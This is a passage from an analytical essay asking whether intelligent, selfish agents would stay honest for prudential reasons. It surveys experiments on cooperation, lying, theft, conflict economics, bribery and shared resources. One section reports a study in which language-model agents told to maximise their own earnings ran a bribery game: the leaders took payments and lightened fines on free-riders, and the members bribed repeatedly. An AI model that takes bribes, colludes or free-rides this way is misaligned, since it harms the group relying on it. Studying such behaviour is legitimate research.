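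A clever player surrounded by less reliable ones may thus have a selfish reason to teach them to cooperate. This supports the prudential argument, but only if the clever player has no better way to profit from their mistakes. A successful betrayal gained only 2 points, so there was little reason to exploit them.

Players were less likely to start a game by cooperating when they could see each other's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma run by Lambrecht and colleagues, 100 people played with the same payoffs and the same chance of continuing. In half of the sessions, a diagram on the screen showed players their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Over the whole session, showing the scores cut the odds of cooperating at the start of a game by about 70 percent. By the tenth game, the difference was about 15 percentage points, though it shrank later.

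The decline was clearest among players who knew they had the higher score. They may have been protecting themselves against partners they expected to defect, or hoping to take advantage of partners they expected to cooperate. Lambrecht and colleagues left both possibilities open in an early version of the paper but favour the first in the published version.

If so, the distrust was expensive and largely unjustified. The less able players' behaviour did not change statistically significantly, and their odds of cooperating while the partner defected rose by about 80 percent. The abler players earned no more than they would have without the information. However, the estimates are imprecise. Cooperation fell nearly as much among the less able players as among the abler ones, and a bigger experiment might have shown that both groups had become suspicious.

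### When nobody can retaliate

Testing what intelligent people do when cheating carries no penalty requires one-shot games, because players in repeated games can punish cheating in later rounds. In a one-shot game, a selfish player who is more intelligent should be more likely to defect.

For *Cognitive Skills Explain Economic Preferences, Strategic Behavior, and Job Attachment among Truckers* (2008), Burks, Carpenter and colleagues had 1,066 trainee truck drivers, rather than the usual university students, play the trust game mentioned in connection with backward induction. Two players had $5 each. The first could send the second either $5 or nothing, and the second could then send back any amount up to $5. The experimenters doubled every transfer.

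If both players sent $5, both ended with $10. But a second player who received the money and returned none of it ended with $15, and the game was then over.

The drivers with higher scores, who were more likely to send the $5, also expected more in return and were more willing to take risks, but the relationship remained after Burks and colleagues controlled for both. As second players, high scorers sent back more to someone who had trusted them and less to someone who hadn't. When they sent back more, they gave up money for no material benefit, so this can't be prudence in the sense that concerns us. It looks more like a taste for reciprocity, or a habit from everyday life, where people usually meet again.

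Al-Ubaydli and colleagues mention two similar experiments with weaker results. In one, with participants aged 9 to 25, test scores did not reliably predict trust and were only marginally related to repaying it. The other found no significant relationship between test scores and either behavior.

Burks and colleagues also found that high scorers were more patient, even when both payments on offer lay in the future. This suggests that they were probably not just better at resisting immediate cash. In everyday life, such patience would raise the discount factor and make retaliation a better deterrent. It is unlikely to explain the results of the repeated games, because they last less than an hour.

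Another group of experiments varies how people think, for example by hurrying them or asking them to reflect. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* combines 67 such studies with 17,647 participants. It tests the hypothesis that intuition leads people to do whatever usually benefits them, which in daily life is often cooperating, while reflection lets them notice when a case is an exception. The combined results supported the idea that intuition makes people more cooperative when they have nothing to gain by it. But researchers who repeated the best-known experiment, in which people had to decide under time pressure, found no effect. These studies don't show what clever people will do, because a person of any intelligence can think hastily or carefully, but they do describe a way in which more thought could make people less honest.

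Evidence on personality and values gives little reason to expect intelligence to make up for a lack of deterrents. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* found no consistent relationship across 48 samples between general mental ability and three exploitative traits, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The results supported neither the stereotype of the evil genius nor the opposite idea that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to compensate. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports on two studies in which people with higher ability showed weaker endorsement of all the moral values measured. Those studies measured attitudes, and people who endorse moral values weakly may still behave honestly.

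### Lying for money

Experiments on lying come closer to fraud, because they let people cheat in secret. Ruffle and Tobol (2016), in *Clever enough to tell the truth*, asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point let a soldier leave half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon, so a soldier who rolled a one and reported a six gained two and a half hours.

Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but the researchers could detect lying in a large group because honest reports should average about 3.5. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment were more honest on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same relationship among 156 civilians playing for cash. According to IZA's *Are you clever enough to tell the truth*, they approached these civilians in a shopping mall, and religious, economic or social background did not explain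 the differences in honesty.

At first, this seems to count against the idea that clever people behave well only when someone is watching. The Independent's *Unusual test reveals how smart you are* discusses several explanations. The abler soldiers may have been honest out of prudence, because they suspected a hidden check and a punishment for lying. They may also have cared more about thinking of themselves as honest. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that people who falsely claim a six find it hard to deny to themselves that they are cheating, so someone who wants to keep a good opinion of themselves might add only a point or two.

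A smaller lie is also less suspicious. A group's average report could be lower because fewer people lied or because the liars were more careful, so a clever soldier who reported a two as a four would have looked more honest than a comrade who reported it as a six.

A much larger body of work on dishonesty doesn't settle the matter. *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments with 44,050 choices, covers die rolls, coin flips, puzzles that people mark themselves and games in which one player can mislead another. How much participants lied depended on the size of the reward, the effects on other people, and the participants' own age and gender. Conclusions differed somewhat between types of experiment, and the researchers found substantial signs of publication bias. A single study of soldiers and shoppers is therefore a weak basis for a general claim that intelligent people lie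 less.

### From a few cents to a theft

The stakes in the repeated games were tiny. In Heidelberg, a point was worth 0.4 euro cents, so someone who betrayed a cooperating partner gained less than one cent and cost the partner about 14 cents. People who kept cooperating showed that they could resist a very small temptation when they expected to lose by giving in.

A larger prize for betrayal could reverse the result. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, betrayal earns more than cooperating once the prize exceeds 117 points, even if the partner would never cooperate again. If high scorers cooperate because they make fewer mistakes in pursuing their own interests, the same consistency should lead them to take a prize of 200. The experiments with a lower chance of continuing partly support this, since high scorers in them mostly stopped cooperating along with everyone else.

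The players also could not conceal their actions, because after every round each learned what the other had done or could work it out from the payoff. A thief or an embezzler can use intelligence to hide the act, choose a victim or leave town, but the players had none of these options. They had equal power, and each could hurt the other by defecting. The results therefore apply most to dealings between equals who can watch each other, such as business partners with access to the same accounts, and much less to burglary, where the victim may never learn who did it.

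Die-roll experiments do let people lie undetected, but the lie harms an experimenter or an army's timetable, and many people who would add a point to a die roll would never rob a neighbour. *The truth about lies* also found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies, so laboratory rates of lying may be a poor guide even to petty cheating elsewhere.

Coercion is even harder to study with these games, because players can't make explicit threats. The closest case is the battle of the sexes in the experiments by Lambrecht and colleagues, where a player can keep choosing their own preferred outcome until the other gives way. When the two outcomes paid 48 and 25, showing people the scores made the abler players hold out more often. When they paid 48 and 12, the abler players conceded more often, and their partners' odds of getting the better outcome rose by 37 percent. Both players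 got nothing in any round without agreement. A player who lost nothing by holding out would have had much less reason to concede.

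## Theft and the cost of guarding against it

The players in these experiments could not buy locks. Outside the laboratory, people who fear thieves pay to guard what they own, and thieves work to get past the guards.

This spending is easy to overlook because the theft itself may only transfer wealth. If a thief takes a $100 radio and values it as much as the owner did, the thief gains what the owner loses. But the economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies and Theft* (1967) that society still loses, because opportunities to steal draw people into thieving who could have been making something useful, and lead owners to spend money on locks and police. All this effort only determines who ends up with the radio. Even if locks prevented every theft in a town, its residents would still have to pay for them.

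### Who pays for security

Suppose 1,000 households each spend $100 a year on security because 20 burglars work in their town, and each burglar steals $3,000 worth of goods a year. The town loses $60,000 a year to theft and spends $100,000 to prevent more. A burglar who lives there and protects his own home pays $100 of that. If he alone stopped stealing, his neighbours would probably spend just as much on security. Even if every household, including his, cut its spending by a twentieth, he would save only $5 a year and give up $3,000 in stolen goods.

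Locks slow down each break-in, but most of them are there because of the other 19 burglars and would remain even if this burglar stopped stealing. He therefore has a good reason to want other people to stop stealing but hardly any reason to stop himself.

Governments spend heavily on security. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, report that California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 percent of what it spent on higher education. That is roughly $380 per resident, though only part of it is due to theft, since prisons also hold people for many other crimes. Governments worldwide spent over $2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, or about 2.3 percent of the world's output. For comparison, estimates of the economic distortion that taxes cause range from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of a country's output.

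These figures leave out what people don't build because someone might take it. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of two regions in southern Italy where mafia activity suddenly intensified. Output per person fell 16 percent below that of a comparison region because private investment shrank.

### Fighting over a prize

Economists study this kind of waste with a *contest model*. Two parties, A and B, spend x and y on trying to win a prize worth V. Each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so A's expected gain is

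Vx/(x + y) − x.

A should keep spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

Vy/(x + y)² = 1.

The condition for B is the same with x and y exchanged, so both spend the same amount. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, or x = V/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize.

If the prize is $100, each party spends $25 on weapons, has an even chance of winning and expects to gain $25. If they shared the prize peacefully, each would get $50. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain why peace is not an equilibrium here. If neither side has any weapons, either can seize almost the whole prize by spending next to nothing. Against an opponent who spends $1, the best reply is to spend $9, which wins 90 percent of the time and gains $81 on average. As in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side can prevent the waste alone, though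 both may foresee it.

Some contests depend more on luck than others. To allow for this, economists change A's chance of winning to xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ), where a higher m gives a greater advantage to whoever spends more. Each party then spends mV/4, for values of m up to 2.

| m | Chance of winning by spending twice as much as the rival | Each party spends on a $100 prize | Each party's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
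| 0.5 | 59% | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 1 | 67% | $25 | $25 |
| 1.5 | 74% | $37.50 | $12.50 |
| 2 | 80% | $50 | $0 |

More contestants also mean more waste. By a formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), ten parties competing for a $100 prize spend a total of $90 when m is 1. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that if the parties fight a series of battles, their total expected spending stays below the value of the prize, though it may come close if even the shortest possible series is long.

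### Cleverer attackers and defenders

If greater intelligence doubles the effect of every dollar both sides spend, nothing changes, because only the ratio of their efforts matters. If it makes the outcome depend less on luck, m rises and both sides end up worse off.

Suppose instead that only A has an advantage, so that m is 1 and each dollar A spends counts for as much as four of B's. Each party then spends $16. A wins 80 percent of the time and gains $64 on average, while B gains $4. Total waste falls from $50 to $32, but A's average gain more than doubles. If each of A's dollars counts for nine of B's, A gains $81. An agent much cleverer than its victims therefore has little to fear from this waste, since it can expect to take most of the prize while spending little.

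By the same arithmetic, a clever owner is protected from a less capable thief. Total waste depends on how evenly matched the two sides are, so improvements in attack don't always make things worse overall. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) similarly finds, in a model of two states with no authority above them, that a greater advantage for the attacker leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

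### Producing goods or seizing them

In the contest model, the prize already exists. Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and other economists extended the model to agents who must also decide how much to produce. In a simple version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, two parties each have 100 units of resources. They turn some into goods and the rest into weapons, then fight over all the goods. When m is 1, each party puts half its resources into weapons. Together they produce 100 units of goods instead of 200, and each expects to get 50.

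If one party has 120 units and the other has 80, both still put 50 units into weapons, so they have equal chances and each expects 50 units of goods. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) gave that name to the tendency of poorer contenders to gain ground on richer ones. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting because it has more to gain by taking the other's output than by adding to its own. According to Hirshleifer, the richer side increases its lead only when conflict is decisive enough.

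The poorer party may even prefer lawlessness. If one party has 400 units and the other has 50, the poorer party puts all 50 into weapons and the richer party puts in 100. The richer party produces 300 units of goods with the rest and expects to keep 200. The poorer party expects to get 100, twice what it could have produced itself. With m at 1, the poorer party does better without property rights whenever its rival has more than three times as much.

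Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, describe an experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith that tested these ideas on pairs of people. When the rules favoured seizing, players produced less. Under some rules, the gap between the two players' incomes was also smaller than the gap between their starting resources.

Intelligence may raise an agent's productivity more than its ability to fight. The agent then has a selfish reason to put fewer resources into weapons, because each unit it diverts to them reduces its production more. But it also loses conflicts more often as a result. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more valuable its resources are in production.

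For example, suppose two parties each have 100 units of resources, but one can make four times as many goods from each unit. The more productive party puts about 42 units into weapons, and its rival puts in about 83. The more productive party then expects to end up with 83 units of goods, and its rival expects 167. If property were secure, they would have 400 and 100. An intelligent producer would therefore gain a great deal from secure property, but an intelligent agent whose main talent is fighting would lose from it.

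### When nobody attacks

People leave each other's possessions alone most of the time, even though the simplest models predict constant fighting. In *The Creation of Effective Property Rights*, Grossman discusses four possible reasons. Attacking may have a large fixed cost. Laws or customs may add to the owner's own defences. The parties may meet repeatedly, as in the games discussed earlier. Finally, owners may build defences in advance, strong enough to make an attack unprofitable.

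Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, analysed deterrence by distinguishing weapons, which can only be used to take property, from fortifications, which can only be used to protect it. They wanted to know when nobody would invest in weapons and all property would be secure.

Suppose an owner first decides how much to spend on guarding property worth $100 and cannot change that decision later. A thief then decides how much to spend on attacking. The thief gets a share of the property equal to his share of their total spending, with each dollar of attack counting as much as θ dollars of guarding. If the owner has spent h dollars, the thief's first dollar brings in about 100θ/h dollars and later ones bring in less, so he stays away if h is at least 100θ.

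| θ | Owner spends on guarding | Thief spends on attacking | Value stolen | Thief's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $30 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.8 | $31 | $23 | $38 | $14 |
| 1 | $25 | $25 | $50 | $25 |

When θ is 0.5 or less, the owner does best by paying for complete deterrence. Above 0.5, complete deterrence costs too much, so the owner tolerates some theft. When θ is 0.3, even an entirely selfish thief has reason to be honest, but only because the owner has spent $30 to make theft unprofitable, and the thief pays none of it. If the thief is clever enough to raise θ to 0.8, he steals. If owners learn to build better locks, θ falls again.

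Duffy and Kim describe an experiment by Carter and Anderton in which defenders likewise moved first. Making predation more effective led to more of it, as the theory predicts.

Strangers who meet only once may also be able to keep the peace without formal property rights. Skaperdas found that such a meeting need not end in conflict, but that one side may still dominate the other when they cooperate.

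### Agents who pay much of the bill themselves

A defender of the prudential argument could reply that a long-lived agent with large holdings would bear more of the resulting security costs than a burglar would. Suppose a theft worth $10 leads a community to spend an extra $40 on security. An agent that pays 1 percent of the bill loses only 40 cents and still profits, but one that pays more than a quarter loses more than it stole. If the extra $40 recurs every year, an agent that stays for 25 years and values future money as much as present money breaks even at a share of only 1 percent.

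Wealthy agents have a lot to lose when their property is insecure. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models a family that grows richer over generations while others prey on it. Eventually its property becomes so insecure that the family pays for enough fortifications to deter predators, and it then accumulates wealth more slowly than before.

However, the family is paying to keep other people from stealing. Its own thefts don't change that cost unless they encourage others to steal or make its victims strike back. A landowner who robs his tenants may cause them to buy locks, but his own walls cost the same as before. The tenants' spending matters to him only if he lives off what they produce, as a ruler who taxes his subjects does. The reply therefore works for an agent that shares a security budget with its victims, such as a large firm that helps pay for a market's common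 guards.

Patience can also make an attack more attractive. In another model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two equal parties compete for a prize in each of two periods. They can stay armed and share it both times, or go to war in the first period. War destroys part of the prize in both periods, but it eliminates the loser, so the winner never has to arm again. If m is 1 and the two periods count equally, war is the better choice when it destroys less than 20 percent of the prize. If the second period counts only half as much, the limit drops to about 14 percent.

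In this model, a successful attacker never meets its victim again, whereas a cheat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma does. The more the attacker cares about the future, the more it values being rid of a rival.

### Agreements to protect property

Agents who foresee the waste may try to prevent it by agreement. In the $100 contest, a reliable agreement to share the prize equally without arming would save each party $25. According to Grossman's *Peace and War in Territorial Disputes* (2004), states can settle peacefully only if each expects to gain more from the settlement than from war and their promises not to attack are credible.

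The first condition doesn't guarantee a fair settlement. If each dollar one agent spends counts as much as nine of its rival's, that agent expects to gain $81 from a contest, so it has no reason to accept $50. Two intelligent parties could avoid the waste by giving the stronger one $90, which would save both of them money but leave the weaker one with very little.

The second condition is hard to meet because disarming makes a party easier to rob. Even after states settle a dispute over territory, they rarely leave the new border unfortified. Skaperdas and Vaidya show how law and custom can reduce the need for arms. In their model, the law secures a fraction σ of the parties' total income Y, and the parties divide the rest by a rule that gives weapons a weight β between 0 and 1. Each party then spends β(1 − σ)Y/4 on arms.

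If two parties divide an income of $100 entirely by force of weapons, with no law, each spends $25 on arms. If the law secures 80 percent of the income, each party's spending drops to $5. If custom also halves the influence of weapons on the division, it drops to $2.50. In what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, weapons have no influence and nobody arms. But a single promise of this kind is reliable only if fighting would destroy at least half of the disputed income. Otherwise, one party could arm slightly, attack its defenceless partner and end up with more than its half share.

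Duffy and Kim tested how much an enforcer helps. In each round of their experiment, ten participants each chose to be a predator or a producer, and producers divided their time between making goods and guarding them. Attack was 3.4 times as effective as guarding. In the predicted equilibrium, 77 percent of the participants are predators and producers spend 77 percent of their time guarding. Each person then gets about 5 percent of what they would have if nobody stole or guarded anything.

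Groups without an enforcer ended up near this outcome. Producers often guarded too little, which attracted more predators, and in a few rounds of one session everybody became a predator and nobody produced anything. In other sessions, an eleventh participant decided how much time all producers had to spend guarding and earned the same as a producer. Predation then almost disappeared, but producers still had to spend about 80 percent of their time guarding, so the predicted income rose only to about 20 percent of what it could have been. Some enforcers tried requiring less guarding, without much success.

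That enforcer shared the producers' interests, which is hard to arrange in practice. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that secure property depends on people trusting the state to keep its commitments beyond any ruler's lifetime. In their view, this takes clear laws, courts, land registries, honest officials and limits on rulers' power. These institutions take a long time to build and are probably easier to destroy. If officials take bribes, for example, a thief can use them to take property from its rightful owner.

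Greater intelligence may help people see why institutions that guard against theft are worth paying for. But a selfish agent can vote for more police with little sacrifice, to protect its own property, and still gain by stealing whenever it expects to escape them.

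## Bribery and damage to shared resources

A theft leaves a victim who wants the property back. When a bribe succeeds, both of the people who know about it have gained. Suppose a builder pays a safety inspector $5,000 to approve a building that would have cost $50,000 to put right. The builder saves $45,000, the inspector earns $5,000, and the future tenants live with a greater risk of fire. Neither party has a reason to retaliate against the other, and either would risk punishment by reporting the deal. (If an official demands money for a permit the applicant is entitled to, the applicant loses and may well complain.)

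*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes a bribe as cooperation between two people that undermines cooperation on a larger scale. Leaders who give contracts to relatives and managers who hire their friends do the same kind of damage.

Repeated dealings can encourage corruption as well as honesty. If a building inspector takes a builder's bribe and fails the building anyway, the builder won't pay next time. Patience and foresight help the two keep their bargain going, just as they help honest traders.

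### The arithmetic of shared damage

Suppose 100 people share a lake equally. One of them can gain 10 by dumping waste in it, which destroys 200 worth of fish. The dumper bears 2 of the damage and profits by 8. The other 99 lose 198 between them, so the group loses a net 190.

Perfect foresight doesn't change the dumper's choice, because these figures already include all the consequences. A dumper who knows that the other 99 will dump too loses 198 to their waste either way, and is still 8 better off for dumping. If all 100 reason like this, each gains 10, loses 200 and ends up 190 worse off.

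An act that gains a person g and does total damage D is profitable for that person if g is greater than sD, where s is the share of the damage that person bears. It harms the group if D is greater than g. With a gain of 10 and a share of one hundredth, any act that does between 10 and 1,000 of damage profits the person but harms the group.

| Situation | Expected cost to the dumper | Expected profit |
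|---|---|---|
| 100 equal users | 2 | 8 |
| 20 equal users | 10 | 0 |
| 10 equal users | 20 | −10 |
| 100 users, but the dumper owns 30 percent of the lake | 60 | −50 |
| 100 equal users and a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 100 | 12 | −2 |

Imitation can also make dumping unprofitable. If one person's dumping leads more than four others to start, the extra damage to that person outweighs the gain. But people who already have their own reasons to dump don't need to see someone else do it first.

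Greater intelligence may reduce the share of the damage that falls on the person who causes it. A clever polluter who owns 30 percent of a lake could sell that stake before anyone notices the dead fish, or pollute a different lake. When a builder bribes an inspector to overlook a fire hazard, neither bears any of the fire risk as long as neither moves into the building.

### When most officials take bribes

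Whether an official gains by taking a bribe also depends on what other officials do. Suppose an official gains 10 from a bribe but loses 50 if an honest colleague reports it. The chance of being reported is proportional to the number of honest colleagues, and is 40 percent when all of them are honest.

An official who takes a bribe of 10 faces an expected penalty of 20 if all colleagues are honest, for an expected loss of 10. If half of the colleagues take bribes, the expected penalty falls to 10 and the official breaks even. If they all do, nobody reports anyone and the official keeps the full bribe.

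The office therefore has two stable equilibria, one in which nobody takes bribes and one in which everybody does. The same selfish official, with the same intelligence, does best by being honest in the first and corrupt in the second. An official who would prefer an honest office can't create one alone.

Weaker penalties can remove the honest equilibrium. If the penalty for exposure is only 20, the expected penalty is never more than 8, so taking bribes pays even among honest colleagues. Muthukrishna and three co-authors reach a similar view of whole societies. Where institutions are strong and legitimate activity pays well, they think several equilibria may exist, and shared norms may be enough for a society to settle on the best one. Where institutions are weak and opportunities poor, they expect only bribery and low spending on public goods.

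Taxes are another example. According to Muthukrishna, the American and British tax authorities couldn't prosecute everyone if evasion became widespread. Most people pay anyway, partly because others seem to. Some may never learn how to cheat, though more intelligent taxpayers are presumably more likely to learn.

### How small groups protect a commons

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a resource are trapped into overusing it, and that outsiders must impose a solution. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting evidence that this is often wrong. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom reports that some groups of fishers, farmers and forest users make their own rules, watch each other and punish offenders at their own expense. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries.

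Ostrom found no specific rules that the successful groups had in common, but eight broader principles distinguished them from the groups that failed. The successful groups had clear boundaries, made those who benefited most contribute most, and let most users help change the rules. They also had monitors, penalties that rose with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments left them free to organise, and large systems had several levels of organisation.

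Monitoring makes violations more likely to be detected. Users may take turns monitoring or pay a monitor from a common fund. Ostrom cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, in which local people were more likely to monitor each other's harvesting if they had a recognised right to harvest. Forests were in better condition where local people monitored each other.

In many of the successful groups, the first penalty was too small to make breaking the rules unprofitable. This puzzled Ostrom, who knew from research on policing that economists recommend making the expected penalty larger than the gain. She interprets the small penalty mainly as a way to inform offenders that others have noticed and would probably notice again, but that the group still trusts them.

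Rising penalties can deter even a selfish user. Suppose dumping waste in the lake gains a user 8, and the other users always catch the dumper, fining the first offence 1 and the second 20. The dumper comes out 7 ahead the first time but would lose 12 the second time, so the dumping stops. Someone who breaks the rule once by mistake loses only 1, and no feud begins. Theoretical work often uses grim trigger, in which a single violation ends cooperation permanently, but none of the groups whose histories Ostrom's team analysed used it.

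A purely selfish user would still rather leave the monitoring to others, since everyone benefits from it. Ostrom points out that making and enforcing rules are public goods, and that a model of people maximising their short-term returns wouldn't predict that anyone provides them. The success of these groups therefore probably depends partly on people who are willing to cooperate as long as most others do. This is a weaker assumption than kindness, but a stronger one than the prudential argument makes.

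Of 33 papers that tested the eight principles, 24 supported them moderately or strongly and only one strongly contradicted them. But the principles describe people who expect to depend on the same resource for years. A fishing company that can empty one bay and sail to the next has much less to fear from the other people who fish there.

More intelligent groups do not always look after a shared resource better. In *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons*, Baggio, Freeman and colleagues (2019) had groups of four collect tokens on a computer screen for 2 cents each. How fast the tokens grew back depended on how many were left, and the players could discuss what to do before each round. After the third of six rounds, the experimenters halved or doubled the growth rate without telling the players.

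Baggio and colleagues measured a group's general intelligence by its average college admission score, and its social intelligence by the lowest score in the group on a test of understanding story characters' intentions. When the growth rate fell, groups that scored high on both collected more tokens and were less likely to exhaust them. Groups with high general but low social intelligence tended to exhaust them sooner. When the growth rate rose, general intelligence was enough to do well.

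One possible explanation is that people who understand a resource also see how much they can gain by getting to it first. They may also need to understand each other before they can agree to hold back.

### The bribery game

Muthukrishna and three co-authors published an experiment in 2017 on how bribery affects cooperation. The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. In each round, every player received 10 points and could put some into a shared pool. Each point in the pool returned 0.3 points to every player in some groups and 0.6 in others.

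One player, chosen at random each round, was the leader and could use tax money to punish the others. Each tax point spent this way removed one point from the punished player if the leader was weak and three if the leader was strong. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader, though these offers were not called bribes in the instructions. For each player, the leader had to choose between accepting the offer, punishing the player and doing nothing.

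These rules make bribery very tempting. A leader gains nothing in that round by punishing a free-rider, but gains a point by accepting even a one-point bribe. A leader who accepts can't then punish the player, so a player may be able to avoid punishment by offering one point. Putting all 10 points into the pool would leave the player 7 points worse off at the lower return and 4 at the higher one.

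Bribery reduced average contributions by 25 percent. Strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as weak leaders. Without bribery, strong leaders raised contributions in the groups with low returns, but with bribery they lowered them. Giving an enforcer more power helps only if the enforcer uses it against free-riders, and here it also raised the price of protection.

Leaders who had grown up in more corrupt countries were somewhat more likely to accept bribes. But those whose families came from more corrupt countries were less likely to, once the analysis controlled for where the players themselves had lived. The experiment didn't measure intelligence, so it can't show whether cleverer players took more bribes.

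The researchers then made the game more transparent. In one version, players could see how much the leader contributed to the pool. In another, they could also see everyone's anonymized contributions and offers, and how the leader responded to each. Full disclosure raised contributions wherever leaders were strong or returns were high, but generally not to the level reached without bribery.

Where leaders were weak and returns were low, full disclosure made no difference, and showing only the leader's contribution reduced contributions further. Muthukrishna explains that people learn from disclosure what others are doing, which discourages bribery only if they already disapprove of it. Otherwise, they learn that everyone pays and how much to offer. In the office example, news that most colleagues take bribes would make an undecided official more likely to take them.

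### The game with artificial agents

In *When Transparency Backfires* (November 2026), Baltaji and Varshney had language models play a version of this game. They ran 4,320 games, each with five copies of the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. They told every agent to maximise its own total earnings, so the games show how agents behave when given a selfish goal.

Each game lasted 15 rounds, and each player received 10 points a round. Each point in the pool returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player. Unlike in the human version, the same leader stayed in charge throughout and could accept a player's payment and still fine that player. Some leaders had only the selfish instruction, some also had to maximise the group's earnings, and others had to put the group first when the two goals conflicted.

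In a third of the games, a scripted player replaced one ordinary member. It contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Half of the games of each kind had public disclosure of everyone's contributions, offers to the leader and fines, and of the leader's response to each offer.

The table shows the group's average earnings per round under leaders given only the selfish instruction. Five players who contributed nothing and paid no fines would together earn 50. If they all contributed everything, they would together earn an average of 125 across the three rates of return.

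| | Luna, no disclosure | Luna, disclosure | Haiku, no disclosure | Haiku, disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 92.5 | 98.4 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| Players can pay the leader | 84.7 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| Payments, with the scripted free-rider | 72.2 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 58.0 |

The two models lost money for different reasons. Luna's leaders fined free-riders less if they had offered the leader a payment. Without disclosure, selfish leaders fined free-riders 1.8 points on average if they had offered a payment and 7.7 if they had not. Leaders instructed to put the group first did the same, with average fines of 0.7 and 2.3. These games had no scripted free-rider. When Luna's members made an offer and escaped a fine, they offered again and contributed nothing in the next round 75 to 83 percent of the time without disclosure, depending on the leader's instructions, and 63 to 94 percent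 of the time with it.

Haiku's members hardly ever offered bribes. But when payments were possible, leaders instructed to be selfish imposed heavier fines and members contributed less, so the group still lost money. Under Haiku leaders with either of the other instructions, allowing payments made no statistically significant difference to earnings.

In almost every condition, the scripted free-rider reduced earnings by more than its own missing contribution could explain. Disclosure often reduced them further. With the free-rider present, disclosure lowered earnings by 15 percent in Luna's groups with selfish leaders, where the other members halved their contributions, and by 4 to 9 percent in Haiku's groups, depending on the leader's instructions. Without the free-rider, the effects were mixed. Disclosure lowered earnings by 7 percent under Luna's selfish leaders but raised them by 9 percent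 under Haiku leaders who put the group first.

Taking bribes may have been a mistake for some of Luna's leaders even if they cared only about their own earnings. Both leaders and members earned less when payments were possible. After a selfish leader refused an offer, the member contributed an average of 2.9 points more in the next round, which was worth between 0.9 and 2 points to the leader, depending on the rate of return. A leader who expects to stay in charge may therefore earn more by refusing a one-point bribe. However, the members whose offers were refused may have differed from the others, and a larger bribe could still be worth taking.

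This game doesn't compare stronger and weaker versions of the same model, so it can't show whether greater capability would correct the mistake. Other tests of language models address that question more directly.

### Intelligence and corruption across countries

*Intelligence and corruption* (Potrafke, 2011) compared estimates of average IQ in 125 countries with an index of how corrupt each country appears to be. The correlation was −0.63, so countries with higher average IQ estimates tended to appear less corrupt.

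A country with an average IQ 12 points higher was about 1.4 points less corrupt on a ten-point scale. After Potrafke controlled for income, democracy, economic globalisation, the origin of the legal system and continent, the difference fell to about 0.6 points. Also controlling for years of schooling left the estimates at a similar size, but they were no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level with two of the three sets of IQ data.

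Potrafke suggests that more intelligent people look further ahead and so give more weight to the future harm from corruption, but the study didn't measure how far ahead people look. Potrafke also describes corruption as rational for the individual but inefficient for society, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, an official who looks further ahead sees more of the harm to society but still bears only a small share of it.

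The IQ data are a serious problem. They come from Richard Lynn, Tatu Vanhanen and their collaborators, who filled in missing scores for some countries with estimates based on neighbouring ones. *Nations and intelligence* quotes a review by Susan Barnett and Wendy Williams, who called the comparisons between countries in Lynn and Vanhanen's work "virtually meaningless". They objected to arbitrary assumptions and selective use of data.

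Jelte Wicherts and colleagues argued that the African scores in particular were too low. Potrafke responded by raising the lowest scores to 76 and then to 80, and the estimated effect of each IQ point grew. This offers only limited reassurance, because raising the lowest scores fits the same differences in corruption into a narrower range of IQ, which tends to increase the estimated effect of each point. It also leaves any errors in the remaining scores uncorrected.

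Even accurate test scores wouldn't show whether intelligence reduces corruption. Corrupt officials can steal the money for schools and clinics, which may lower children's scores. Wealth can improve both education and government. People who live under honest institutions may also have more reason to study, because connections matter less to their careers. Controlling for income and schooling helps only if both are measured well and no other important factor is left out.

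*Quality of Institutions* (2012) found that countries with higher IQ scores tended to have better institutions, but warned against concluding that more intelligent populations build better ones. It put more emphasis on how well people understand the rules of their institutions and cooperate within them.

Mohammad Reza Farzanegan's later study of 94 countries makes Potrafke's explanation more specific. According to the University of Marburg's *New Publication in Empirical Economics* (2019), Farzanegan found that higher average cognitive ability went with less corruption only in countries with relatively good legal systems. This finding has the same problems of causation as the earlier work, but the office example would lead us to expect it. An official who looks ten years ahead has a reason to refuse a bribe if prosecution is likely, but a reason to accept if they expect ten years of bribes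 without prosecution.

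## Threats, extortion and rule by the stronger party

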